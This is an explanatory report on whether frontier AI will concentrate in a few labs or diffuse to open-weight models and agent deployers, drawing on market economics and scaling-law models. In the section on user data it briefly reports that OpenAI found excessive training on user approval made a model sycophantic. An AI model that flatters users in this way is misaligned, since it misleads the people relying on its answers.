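# Whether frontier AI will stay concentrated in a few large platforms or spread to individual developers and agent deployers

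## What could concentrate, what could spread, and who expects which

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these models and sell access to them while keeping them on servers the companies control. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download, which are some months behind the leading ones. Over the next five to ten years, a few large platforms could come to supply nearly all advanced AI, or individual developers and ordinary firms could run and shape the technology themselves. Some well-informed people expect the first outcome, some expect the second, and some expect both in different parts of the industry.

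### Making a model and running it

An AI model is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers in those operations that training sets, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them, sometimes trillions. They start out random. A training program feeds the network a passage of text, and the network gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It is minimizing the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts and much else that helps it predict text. Developers call this stage pre-training. In post-training, they adjust the same weights further, using worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer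 or that a program can check.

Inference means running a finished model, whose weights no longer change. The model takes in a request and produces one token at a time, adding each to the text so far before producing the next.

Training and inference both use compute, which means the quantity of calculation or the hardware that supplies it. A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and inference about two per weight for each token of output. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token, and its developers trained it on roughly 22 tokens per weight, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). That comes to about 15 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁴ operations, as much arithmetic as the finished model would need to write 44 trillion tokens.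 Training requires this compute before the model has any customers, while inference uses a small amount for each token for as long as the model is in service. Inference compute has grown since late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models that write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Analysts often count hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Effective compute is raw training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data.

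Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and the necessary hardware can run it. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, only through its owner's service, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build several open-weight models, distinguishes them from models that are open source in the stricter sense, which also release their training data and code. His Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026), puts DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi in the first group and the Allen Institute's OLMo in the second. A licence can still restrict the use of downloaded weights. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires companies that sell inference on the model to make a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. A closed model's capabilities can also spread a little through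 distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

An agent is a model plus ordinary software that lets it act. The software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes out which tool to use and how. The software carries out that step, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next step, until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Developers can build an agent without training the model or even having a copy of its weights.

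### The layers of the industry

At Davos in January 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, described AI as "a five-layer cake" of energy, chips, cloud data centers, models and applications (Quartz, 2026). Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements also count five layers, but with data tools instead of energy.

In rough outline, the AI supply chain starts with chip designers, which sell processors to data center owners. The largest of these owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and usually Oracle) are called hyperscalers. AI labs train models on data center capacity they own or rent. Agent deployers are the people and firms that build or run agents on models they did not train. They buy access to a model or download one. Most users see only the final application.

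One company can operate at several layers. Google designs its own chips, owns data centers, trains the Gemini models and sells agents that run on them. Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains* reports that the Bank's researchers found large US firms, including Nvidia and Apple, at work across the whole chain. A platform owner is a company that controls a frontier model, or the cloud or product through which others must reach it. Much of the dispute is about how much power that position gives.

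Firms at different layers of the AI industry can want opposite things. Nvidia has a financial interest in open models spreading widely. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) explains that if all the demand for chips came from a few giant customers, they would design their own and reduce Nvidia's profits. A very concentrated chip business may therefore end up funding the spread of open models.

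### Who can train, who can run, who can build

"Will AI concentrate?" runs together at least three questions, and the answers need not match.

Very few organisations can train a frontier model. In his essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski of the Laude Institute, which convenes researchers who work on open AI, puts the full cost of a new one in the billions of dollars. Money and chips may not be enough. *The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay, reports that by mid-2026 SpaceX had so much spare hardware that it was renting 220,000 chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had also bought the coding tool Cursor and trained its own Grok 4.5 on Cursor's data, yet the essay still places Grok 4.5 short of the true frontier. The essay lists ten labs in the world that operate at scale: five American, four Chinese and Mistral in France. SpaceX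 is one of the ten, so fewer than ten can reach the frontier.

Running a capable model is much cheaper. When Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the download was 595 gigabytes and expected it to run on two Mac Studio computers at $10,000 each, which a firm can easily afford but most hobbyists would find expensive. But the newest open models are growing. Kimi K3, released that July, has 2.8 trillion weights according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), against about one trillion for its predecessor. At the same storage per weight, it would take up about 1.7 terabytes, more than those two machines can hold. Anyone may download K3, but few people can run it at home. The rest can rent it from companies that host open models.

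Building an agent can take no technical skill at all. HubSpot, which sells software to sales and marketing departments, offers a product called Breeze that lets customers make an agent by filling in a template. Breeze selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's, so customers have no say in whose model their agent uses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, documents 30 widely used agents and finds that nearly all of them depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, though nine let the user choose among providers. The index includes only ready-made, general-purpose products with a large audience or a significant company behind them, so it provides little evidence about individual developers who use downloaded models. For the mass market, though, it shows that the ability to build agents has spread very widely while the underlying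 models still come mostly from a few companies.

### The frontier of today and the frontier of last year

A second ambiguity, as serious as the first, is that "frontier AI" can mean either the best AI right now or a fixed level of ability that was the best at some earlier date.

In December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, scores them 94.1 and 95.5 respectively on a composite scale where 100 is the best result of the period. Anyone with enough hardware could now own a model about as good as one that had recently led the field. But OpenAI had already introduced its first reasoning models, which moved the frontier. Open models had therefore caught up with frontier AI if the term means GPT-4o's level, but not if it means the best model in existence. People who agree on every score and date can still disagree about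 whether open models had caught up, because they define the frontier differently.

People can also agree on a forecast and still disagree about whether it means concentration or spread. Suppose two people both expect the best open-weight model to stay a steady number of months behind the best closed one for the next decade. One concludes that frontier AI will spread to everyone, because each level of capability the leading labs reach will soon be free to download, while the other concludes that it will stay concentrated, because throughout the decade a few companies will have capabilities nobody else has.

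How much a better model is worth depends on the task. Once a downloadable model sorts invoices well, a better closed model adds little, and the downloadable one will stay good enough. But when a defender is trying to find a security flaw before an attacker does, a few months' head start can be worth almost any price. The labs' finances also depend on a lead of a few months. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, observes that a lab recoups a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before the model becomes "sub-frontier" and margins shrink.

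People who track this gap usually call it the lag, meaning the time since closed models first reached the best open-weight model's current level. Measuring it requires a metric for general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, an evaluation group, instead reports a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) warns that any single number for the gap obscures which abilities open and closed models have.

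### Who expects what

East Wind's *Capital and Industry*, an investor's mid-2025 essay on LessWrong, argues that money will keep frontier AI concentrated. It describes a loop in which a strong model brings in revenue, revenue attracts investors, and their money buys the chips and researchers that produce the next strong model. It concludes that the contenders are already set and that no new pool of capital is likely to back another. *The Warring States Period*, apparently by the same writer a year later, partly retracts this, because investors and large, cash-rich companies were more willing to fund challengers than the writer had expected, and the lead changed hands more often. In the essay's words, the frontier "has reopened, but it has not democratized". The writer would return to something like the earlier view if one lab's models began to decisively speed up that lab's own research.

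Konwinski shares the diagnosis but draws a different lesson. Writing in July 2026, he sees scarce compute and many of the best researchers gathering inside a few closed labs, which then decide who may work at the frontier and on what. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) reports the same worry among researchers and executives at a meeting that Konwinski's institute had convened the day before. Konwinski is warning of an outcome he thinks people can still prevent by funding a large research commons, though he grants that it would not match the budgets of the biggest labs.

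There is also an argument for concentration at the level of agents. If models keep getting better at everything, every company that builds on one is a thin wrapper that the model's owner will eventually absorb. *The Untrainable* (saranormous, 2026), written by an investor, describes this argument and rejects it, but takes it seriously as a view that many of the investor's colleagues hold.

Andrew Trask makes the boldest claim for diffusion in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* (June 2026). He expects even the current frontier to belong to whoever combines models best, which is a stronger claim than that last year's level of capability becomes cheap. Different models make different mistakes, so a weighted combination of several can beat each of its members. When a lab releases a stronger model, the network adds it and moves ahead again. Many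 of the combined models are closed, however, so a few companies could still own most of them even if Trask is right about who holds the top score.

Trask and Konwinski both appeal to the early internet, but they disagree over whether diffusion follows from the technology or has to be fought for. Trask holds that the network won because linked machines were always stronger than any single machine. Konwinski says that it stayed open because of decisions particular people made, and that it could have become closed.

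Grogan also expects AI to spread, but for a different reason. Much of a model's practical ability now comes from post-training, extra computation at the time of use and the software around the model, so in Grogan's view a giant pre-training run no longer protects the company that paid for it from competitors. Grogan expects profits to move to the firms that build applications. The argument relies on the premise that open models have already reached frontier performance. Grogan also predicts a separate, classified line of AI under government control, so only commercial AI would spread.

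In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, Lambert (2026) expects the true frontier labs to form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, because people who rely on coding agents for their work will keep paying for the best one. He also expects those labs to hold back their best models from outside developers for a while, which would matter a great deal to agent deployers. But open models should take a growing share of repetitive automation, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a post in Lambert's newsletter. The two are splitting because progress now depends on kinds of work that are scarcely recorded on the public web, and outsiders find those much harder to copy than early language models, according to another post, *What comes next with open models*. Lambert has spent years building open models and would like them to do well, so his expectation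 that the closed labs will draw ahead is not wishful thinking.

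## Economic theory: high fixed costs, low running costs and competition

The usual economic argument for concentration starts from the high cost of making a model and the low cost of running it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a developer's costs into a large one-off cost for pre-training, a smaller one for adapting the model to each line of work, and a low running cost per answer. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. When they wrote, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens from GPT-4o, a price they took to be close to the running cost.

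High fixed costs and low running costs favour large developers, because they can spread the cost of training over more customers. Korinek and Vipra add several forces that could reinforce this advantage. A developer can train one model and sell it to many industries, from hospitals to software firms (economies of scope). Users generate data that may improve the next model, and they get used to the product they have. Ties to a cloud owner can bring cheap compute. Korinek and Vipra doubt some of these premises, however, and the market they describe was fiercely competitive.

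### Two developers with the same training bill

Suppose two developers each spend $2 billion training equally good models, and each pays $2 to produce a batch of a million tokens. One developer sells a billion batches over the life of its model, and the other sells 250 million. Each developer's average cost per batch is its training cost divided by the number of batches it sells, plus the $2 running cost.

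| | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Batches sold | 1 billion | 250 million |
| Training cost per batch | $2 | $8 |
| Running cost per batch | $2 | $2 |
| Average cost per batch | $4 | $10 |
| Result at a price of $5 | $1 billion profit | $1.25 billion loss |
| Result at a price of $2 | $2 billion loss | $2 billion loss |

At $5 the larger developer does well and the smaller one struggles, but the price may not stay there. Training costs are already spent, so selling at any price above the $2 running cost is better than not selling. If customers see the two models as interchangeable, each developer gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches $2, at which point neither recovers any of its training costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The larger developer's lower average cost does not protect it, although larger financial reserves might.

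Korinek and Vipra thought the market of late 2024 was close to this. People comparing answers from the two top-ranked models would have preferred OpenAI's to Google's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers believed that prices barely covered running costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a sudden price drop among closed models of middling ability, with no matching drop among open ones, which hints at the same thing.

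A price war benefits customers while it lasts, but it is poor evidence that the market will stay competitive. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through years of losses before a shake-out left one or a few of them earning monopoly profits. In the example, if the smaller developer leaves the market, the survivor can supply all 1.25 billion batches at an average cost of $3.60 and then raise its price. Bertrand competition cannot fully explain the market either. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), if nothing made it difficult to switch providers, they would all compete away their gains from serving clients and leave the market. Since they have not left, either product differences or the difficulty of switching must be keeping prices up, or investors must expect to be paid later.

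### How large is a large fixed cost?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. The example qualifies, since one developer could supply everybody for $4.5 billion and two would need $6.5 billion. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that high fixed costs and low running costs are not enough to create one. If a single factory can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants, a second would be a waste. But once demand outgrows the first factory, a rival may build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. Whether a market is a natural monopoly therefore depends on how large the fixed cost is relative to demand. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion a year for running OpenAI's models and more than $10 billion in revenue.

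The worked example partly supports them. If both developers sell ten times as much, their average costs fall to $2.20 and $2.80, and both can cover their costs at a price of $3. But a larger market doesn't prevent a price war, and the training bill will not stay at $2 billion. Korinek and Vipra cite growth of about threefold a year in spending on compute for frontier training. If the training bill also grows tenfold, the smaller developer's average cost returns to $10. They say it is unclear whether the required investment or the expected profits will grow faster, and theory cannot answer that question.

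Goldstein and Salib also compare revenue with the cost of one training run. They acknowledge that frontier companies lose money overall, and attribute the losses mostly to spending on research and growth. But for a company that has to release a better model every few months, research is part of the fixed cost of staying at the frontier, so their comparison probably makes entry look easier than it is.

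Goldstein and Salib make a stronger case that followers can match earlier models for much less money. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while DeepSeek reported a little over $5 million for V3, a better model released less than two years later. Goldstein and Salib concede that the $5 million leaves out the research behind the model, but they answer that others can now use that research. They compare AI to a railway whose construction cost halves every eight months, so the first line would soon face competitors. This is a good argument that any fixed level of ability will spread, but a much weaker one about the frontier, where each new model costs more to build than the last.

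Fast replacement of models makes it easier for leaders to change, which people often cite as a reason not to worry about concentration, but it may also reduce the number of firms that can afford to compete. Suppose a better model appears when the larger developer has made only half its expected sales. Its average cost rises from $4 to $6, so it loses money at the $5 price that had looked profitable.

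### Learning from users and the trouble of leaving

Social networks concentrated partly because each new member made them more useful to the others. AI models have little of this network effect. Korinek and Vipra note that one person gains almost nothing when another joins ChatGPT. They give more weight to the data that users generate, but do not consider it the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each extra piece of data adds less than the one before.

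Goldstein and Salib go further and call user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". Models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning on problems and virtual workplaces that engineers build, and OpenAI found in 2025 that too much training on users' approval made a model sycophantic. Their claim still seems too strong. SpaceX's use of Cursor's data to train Grok 4.5 suggests that records of skilled people at work are valuable to a developer, though evidently not enough to reach the frontier. Goldstein and Salib also allow that user data could matter again if models have to learn jobs in the real world.

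Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Contested Ground*, a Harvard study of contestable markets that compares AI with the internet companies of the 2000s. They find that network effects and data loops, which helped those companies dominate, are weak in AI so far. Zero prices, which also helped, are mostly absent because running a model costs real money, so a newcomer can undercut a $20 subscription in a way it could not undercut a free search engine. They warn that network effects and data loops could return if companies build AI into platforms that connect users and collect their data.

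Their survey of business leaders in May 2025 found that 80.4% of the organisations that answered this question used tools built on more than one underlying model, and 38.4% used four or more. Only 0.5% of the people on a Harvard mailing list responded, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts. All four authors disclose industry ties. Farronato joined an advisory council at Anthropic after collecting the data, and the other three have advised technology firms, including Microsoft. More fundamentally, using several models doesn't show that switching between them is easy. A bank that uses one model for email and another for code may find both hard to replace.

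Buying several models does show that customers see differences between them. Goldstein and Salib regard these differences as another obstacle to monopoly, since people who like Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics may pay for both indefinitely. The differences also make the price war less severe. A developer whose customers have a reason to prefer it can charge more than $2 without losing them all, so several firms can stay in the market, each with a little market power.

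### Ties to cloud owners

All the arguments about price assume that a challenger can buy the compute it needs. A cloud owner that also makes models might refuse to sell capacity to a rival or offer it worse terms. Korinek and Vipra give the example of Microsoft, which in 2024 was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models. However, combining the cloud and model businesses can also lower prices, because a single company adds one profit margin instead of two.

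Asoni and colleagues count about 1,600 firms making AI applications, 85 developing foundation models, 30 supplying compute, 20 designing chips and 5 manufacturing them. Mergers and partnerships across these layers can reduce concentration. Nvidia's support for newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google more competition, and those three design their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. A lab that gets compute at cost from a partner can also train a larger model than if it raised the same sum from investors and paid market rates. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave these ties out, so their conclusion applies only to the market for models. Low-cost followers and weak network effects weaken the argument from control of compute the least of all the arguments for concentration.

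### The ceiling set by free models

Now add an open-weight model to the example. Several hosting firms run it at the same $2 per batch and, with no training bill to recover, sell it for about $2. The most that a closed developer can charge is then:

highest price = price of the open model + extra value of the closed model + cost of switching

Suppose there are no switching costs, and that 800 million of the larger developer's billion batches are routine work, on which the closed model's output is worth only 20 cents more per batch than the open model's. The other 200 million are hard jobs, on which it is worth $10 more. The developer can keep all its customers by charging $2.20 per batch, which leaves $200 million after running costs towards a $2 billion training bill. Or it can charge $12, lose the routine work and earn the full $2 billion from the hard jobs. If a better open model then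 cuts the advantage on hard jobs to $4, the same sales would bring in only $800 million. The developer's earnings therefore depend on its lead over open models, which it has to keep renewing. Even with that lead, it may earn nothing towards training if a second closed developer has an equally good model, because the two will undercut each other.

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects this kind of divided market, with closed models as luxury goods and open models handling most of the work. In its scenarios, a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18–38 billion by 2030, while the cost of reaching the previous frontier falls to around $5 million. These figures are extrapolated from assumptions, and the $5 million covers only further training of an open model that someone else paid to develop.

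Open models can hold prices down even if few customers move to them, because a buyer who could credibly leave can bargain for a lower price. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this effect as "outside-option credibility rather than realized substitution". The effect has limits, however. *State of AI* (2026) finds that even drastic price differences do not fully shift demand in usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one connection. Customers may stay with a more expensive model because it is better enough to justify the price, or because switching is difficult. The first explanation seems more likely on OpenRouter, which makes switching technically easy, although a developer may still have spent months fitting an application to one model.

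The price ceiling also depends on someone continuing to fund free models. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give away Llama because it earned its money from advertising and had started too far behind to sell a leading model. But in 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Licence terms like Kimi K3's could also push the price of a hosted open model above its running cost. For closed labs, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that the pressure falls mainly on the sale of model access. A lab that depends on those sales could lose its margin before it has built other strengths, such as distribution or proprietary data.

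### Could some market power be useful?

If competition removes all profit, nobody has a commercial reason to fund the next model. Goldstein and Salib therefore defend a modest amount of market power. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who see temporary monopoly profits as the reward for innovation. A firm has little reason to innovate if it faces so little competition that it doesn't need to improve, or so much that it can't profit from improving. A frontier of about four firms, with cheap followers some months behind, might be close to ideal. So Goldstein and Salib would leave the industry alone for now, and particularly oppose regulating it like a utility, with official control of prices and quality.

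They also sketch a future in which AI companies have no market power. By 2045 the world economy is about six times its present size, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to around 1%, or $100 billion each. They offer this only as one possibility, but it fits badly with their defence of market power. Prices cover little more than the cost of running the models, so either training the next model has become cheap enough to fit into that margin, or someone else is paying for it. An industry that pays for expensive frontier training from its own sales needs larger margins, at least for a while after each release.

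### Openness as a way to keep customers

A developer can also hold on to customers by making its model easy to build on. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study this with a model of two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer sets a fee and decides how open to be. Openness here covers documentation, tools and usage rights as well as downloadable weights. A deployer, for example a company that makes a coding assistant, pays the fee and puts effort *Q* into adapting the AI model. More effort makes a better product, and use of the product rises in step. The adaptation costs the deployer

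*cQ*² / (1 + *η*)

where *c* sets how expensive adaptation is and *η* is the degree of openness. In the second period a rival offers an equally capable model, and the deployer chooses between them.

Two kinds of knowledge affect that choice. Whatever the incumbent published in the first period also makes the rival's model easier to adapt, and divides the cost of doing so by 1 + *η*₁. Experience with the incumbent's model makes it cheaper to continue, and divides that cost by 1 + *kQ*₁, where *k* is the strength of learning. By then both developers charge the same low fee and are fully open, so the deployer stays with the incumbent if

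*kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁

that is, if its private experience is worth at least as much as the public knowledge.

The incumbent's best strategy depends on *k*. When learning is weak, the incumbent charges a high fee, opens up fully and lets the deployer leave later, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. When learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the deployer stays (Defend). When learning is stronger still, it cuts the fee (Dominate). The deployer then uses the model more and learns more, and the incumbent can be more open without losing the deployer. So openness first falls and then rises as learning gets stronger.

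The "openness trap" can arise if a government requires full openness from an incumbent that would have chosen Dominate. Since the deployer will then leave anyway, the incumbent has no reason to keep its fee low. Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with revenue of 5 per unit of use, *c* = 1, a fee of either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness of at most 1.5. Without the rule, at *k* = 0.26, their formulas give a fee of 0.5, openness of 1.41 and first-period effort of 5.4. With it, openness rises only to 1.5, but the fee rises to 2.5 and first-period effort falls to 3.1. Second-period effort rises slightly, from 13.6 to 14.1, because the rival's model is easier to adapt. Total welfare, which counts users and all the firms, falls by about 3%.

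At *k* = 0.25, however, the same rule raises welfare by about 6%. With these values the model covers learning strengths from 0 to 0.267, and the trap occurs only above 0.257. The result shows that developers may respond to an openness rule by raising prices, but it gives little reason to expect that such rules will usually backfire.

The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience is portable, meaning that part of what it has learned also helps it adapt the rival's model. Charging a low fee today then secures less loyalty later, so Dominate may no longer be worthwhile for the incumbent. If the incumbent was never going to charge the low fee, an openness rule cannot take it away. Agent deployers who download a model's weights can keep using it, but they may still find it expensive to switch if their tests, prompts and knowledge of typical failures suit only one family of models.

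### What such models can predict

Korinek and Vipra's own work shows that this kind of theory only loosely constrains forecasts. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market in which GPT-4 had a significant lead and OpenAI took most of the revenue. By November 2024 they counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. The market had high fixed costs and low running costs at both dates. The theory implies that concentration becomes more likely if training costs grow faster than the market, if a lead lasts long enough to pay for its successor, or if experience with one model is useless with another, but it doesn't predict whether any of these will happen.

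Observed behaviour can also fit several theories. A developer that charges low fees and keeps its customers may be following the Dominate strategy, but Xu and colleagues note that a better product or good marketing would produce the same pattern. To measure learning directly, they propose randomly assigning teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing what it costs the teams to adapt that model and a rival to new tasks. Even a clean result would apply only to models of similar ability, because they hold capability equal. They also leave out deployers that run downloaded weights themselves.

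Labs might not stay equally capable. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the lab with the best internal model builds the next one faster. If that loop is strong, the lab's lead grows and the price ceiling rises with it, but followers catch up and the ceiling falls if progress gets harder quickly enough. The price models take the size and length of the lead as given, but both depend on how much extra capability a developer gets from extra compute.

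## Scaling-law models: whether more compute buys a lasting lead

When computing gets cheaper, small and large developers both gain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) splits the gain into two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. The performance effect raises the performance that any given budget can buy, including the largest. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021 almost anyone could afford that classifier, but a developer who still spent $1,000 could train a better one.

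Pilz and colleagues compare a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. If a model gains a useful ability once its performance passes a threshold, then as efficiency improves, the large investor reaches that threshold first, the company second and the individual last. By then the large investor's models have newer abilities that the individual's model lacks. So capabilities can spread steadily while the same few developers stay ahead.

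How much the lead is worth depends on how performance rises with spending, which Pilz and colleagues leave open. If performance has a ceiling, the leader gets stuck just below it and the others catch up. For example, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and nobody has gained much from improving them since. However, the largest investors have raised their budgets much faster than everyone else, which works against catching up.

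### A thousand dollars against a growing budget

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a July 2025 working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT, concludes that a small developer with a fixed budget nearly catches up with one whose budget keeps growing. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises the argument in a research brief, *AI* (2026).

It starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates compute to loss. Loss is the average of −log *p* that training minimizes, so a lower loss means better prediction of text. For a developer that divides its compute sensibly between model size and data,

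*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is effective training compute. *E* is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is reducible loss. In the Chinchilla study, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, *A* comes to about 1,070 and *α* to about 0.155. With so small an exponent, halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

Now take two developers who each start with $1,000. At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, that buys 10²⁰ operations. Three factors then multiply their effective compute each year:

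- Better hardware multiplies it by 1.4 for both developers.
- Better algorithms and data multiply it by 2.8 for both.
- Rising investment multiplies it by 3.57, but only for one of them.

The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows by *a* = 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year, and the other's by *b* = 3.92 × 3.57 ≈ 14 times. After *t* years the difference between their losses is

Δ*L*(*t*) = *A C*₀^(−*α*) [*a*^(−*αt*) − *b*^(−*αt*)]

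where *C*₀ is the 10²⁰ operations they both began with. The first factor, *A C*₀^(−*α*), is about 0.85. The gap is zero at the start and zero again in the distant future, when both bracketed terms have vanished. In between it has one peak, where its rate of change is zero:

(*b*/*a*)^(*αt*) = ln *b* / ln *a*

Taking logarithms and solving for *t* gives

*t** = ln(ln *b* / ln *a*) / (*α* ln(*b*/*a*)) = 0.658 / (0.155 × 1.273) ≈ 3.3 years

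The gap at that point is about 0.20. By year ten it has fallen to about 0.09, although one developer now spends $336 million and the other still spends $1,000. The date of the peak does not depend on the size of the starting budget, only on the growth rates and the exponent. Newer growth rates hardly move it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times and the growth in training costs at 3.5 times, which gives a peak after 3.2 years. (Murray, in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article for MIT's business school, reports a peak after roughly five years, which these inputs do not reproduce.)

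Real frontier developers start far ahead. If the growing developer begins with $1 billion instead of $1,000, the gap in loss is about 0.75 on the first day, then shrinks to 0.10 by year ten. If that developer never raised its budget, the gap in year ten would be 0.09, so a decade of exponential spending would add only 0.01 to its lead. Lynch told Murray that companies should treat scale as "a short-term strategy".

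A loss gap of 0.09 is not necessarily small. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that as the losses converge, a reader needs more and more text to tell the two models apart. By the standard formula for such a test, a perfect judge who accepts a 5% chance of error needs about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and about 30, or a sentence or two, in year ten. Human readers are much worse judges, but the models are still far from identical.

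The fixed budget doesn't fit well for the companies that publish the best open-weight models, because their training runs also grow. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's effective compute and both companies' compute grows fourteenfold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after ln 10 / ln 14 ≈ 0.87 years, or about ten months, and stays ten months behind for as long as both keep growing at that rate. The meek-models calculation applies better to a university group or an ordinary firm that trains its own models than to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

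It also assumes that both developers learn to predict the same fixed body of text. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researchers are unsure whether the result holds for models that learn from synthetic data or from examples chosen during training. This is a large exception because so much progress now comes from reinforcement learning.

### Running models on a fixed budget

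Compute also improves answers after training, when a model writes out longer reasoning or makes several attempts at a problem. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson treat this case separately and again find diminishing returns.

Repeated attempts show why. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the share of problems solved within *k* attempts often follows

log(share solved) ≈ *c k*^(−*d*)

with *c* negative and *d* positive, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Take *c* = −1 and *d* = 0.5 for illustration. One attempt solves 37% of the problems, 100 attempts solve 90%, and 10,000 solve 99%. The first hundredfold increase gains 53 percentage points and the second gains 9. Someone with a fixed budget can afford more attempts each year as chips and models become more efficient, and so eventually reaches the flat part of the curve too. Gundlach, Lynch and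 Thompson also looked at commercial models that users could run on a fixed budget, and saw their capabilities converging quickly, though on sparse data.

Gains from more inference compute level off much sooner on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, all six models tested stopped improving much within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, several models were still improving at the largest budget tested, with no clear pattern across developers.

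These results concern the compute spent on a single task. Pilz and colleagues point out that a company with a lot of hardware can also run many more agents at once, even after its models have reached a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how large the economic return on those extra agents would be. Because a thousand adequate agents can do work that one excellent agent cannot, that return may matter more for concentration than the return on single-task compute.

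### Meek and mighty metrics

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which shares all three of the first paper's authors, keeps the earlier calculation but claims it applies much less generally. People care about what a model can do for them, and a gap between models may grow on that measure even as it closes in loss.

Fogelson and colleagues consider any performance measure *P*(*C*) that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. They call it meek if the gap between two developers eventually disappears, whatever their rates of growth:

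*P*(*b^t C*₀) − *P*(*a^t C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞, for all *b* > *a* > 1 and all *C*₀ > 0

A metric that fails this test is called "mighty". On such a metric, faster growth in compute can produce a permanent lead, which may stay constant or keep widening.

Their first theorem is that every metric with an upper bound is meek. Both developers' scores keep rising but can't pass the bound, so they approach the same limit. A benchmark scored from 0 to 100% is therefore meek whatever it tests. If the gap between open and closed models narrows as both near 100%, that is weak evidence that their underlying abilities are converging.

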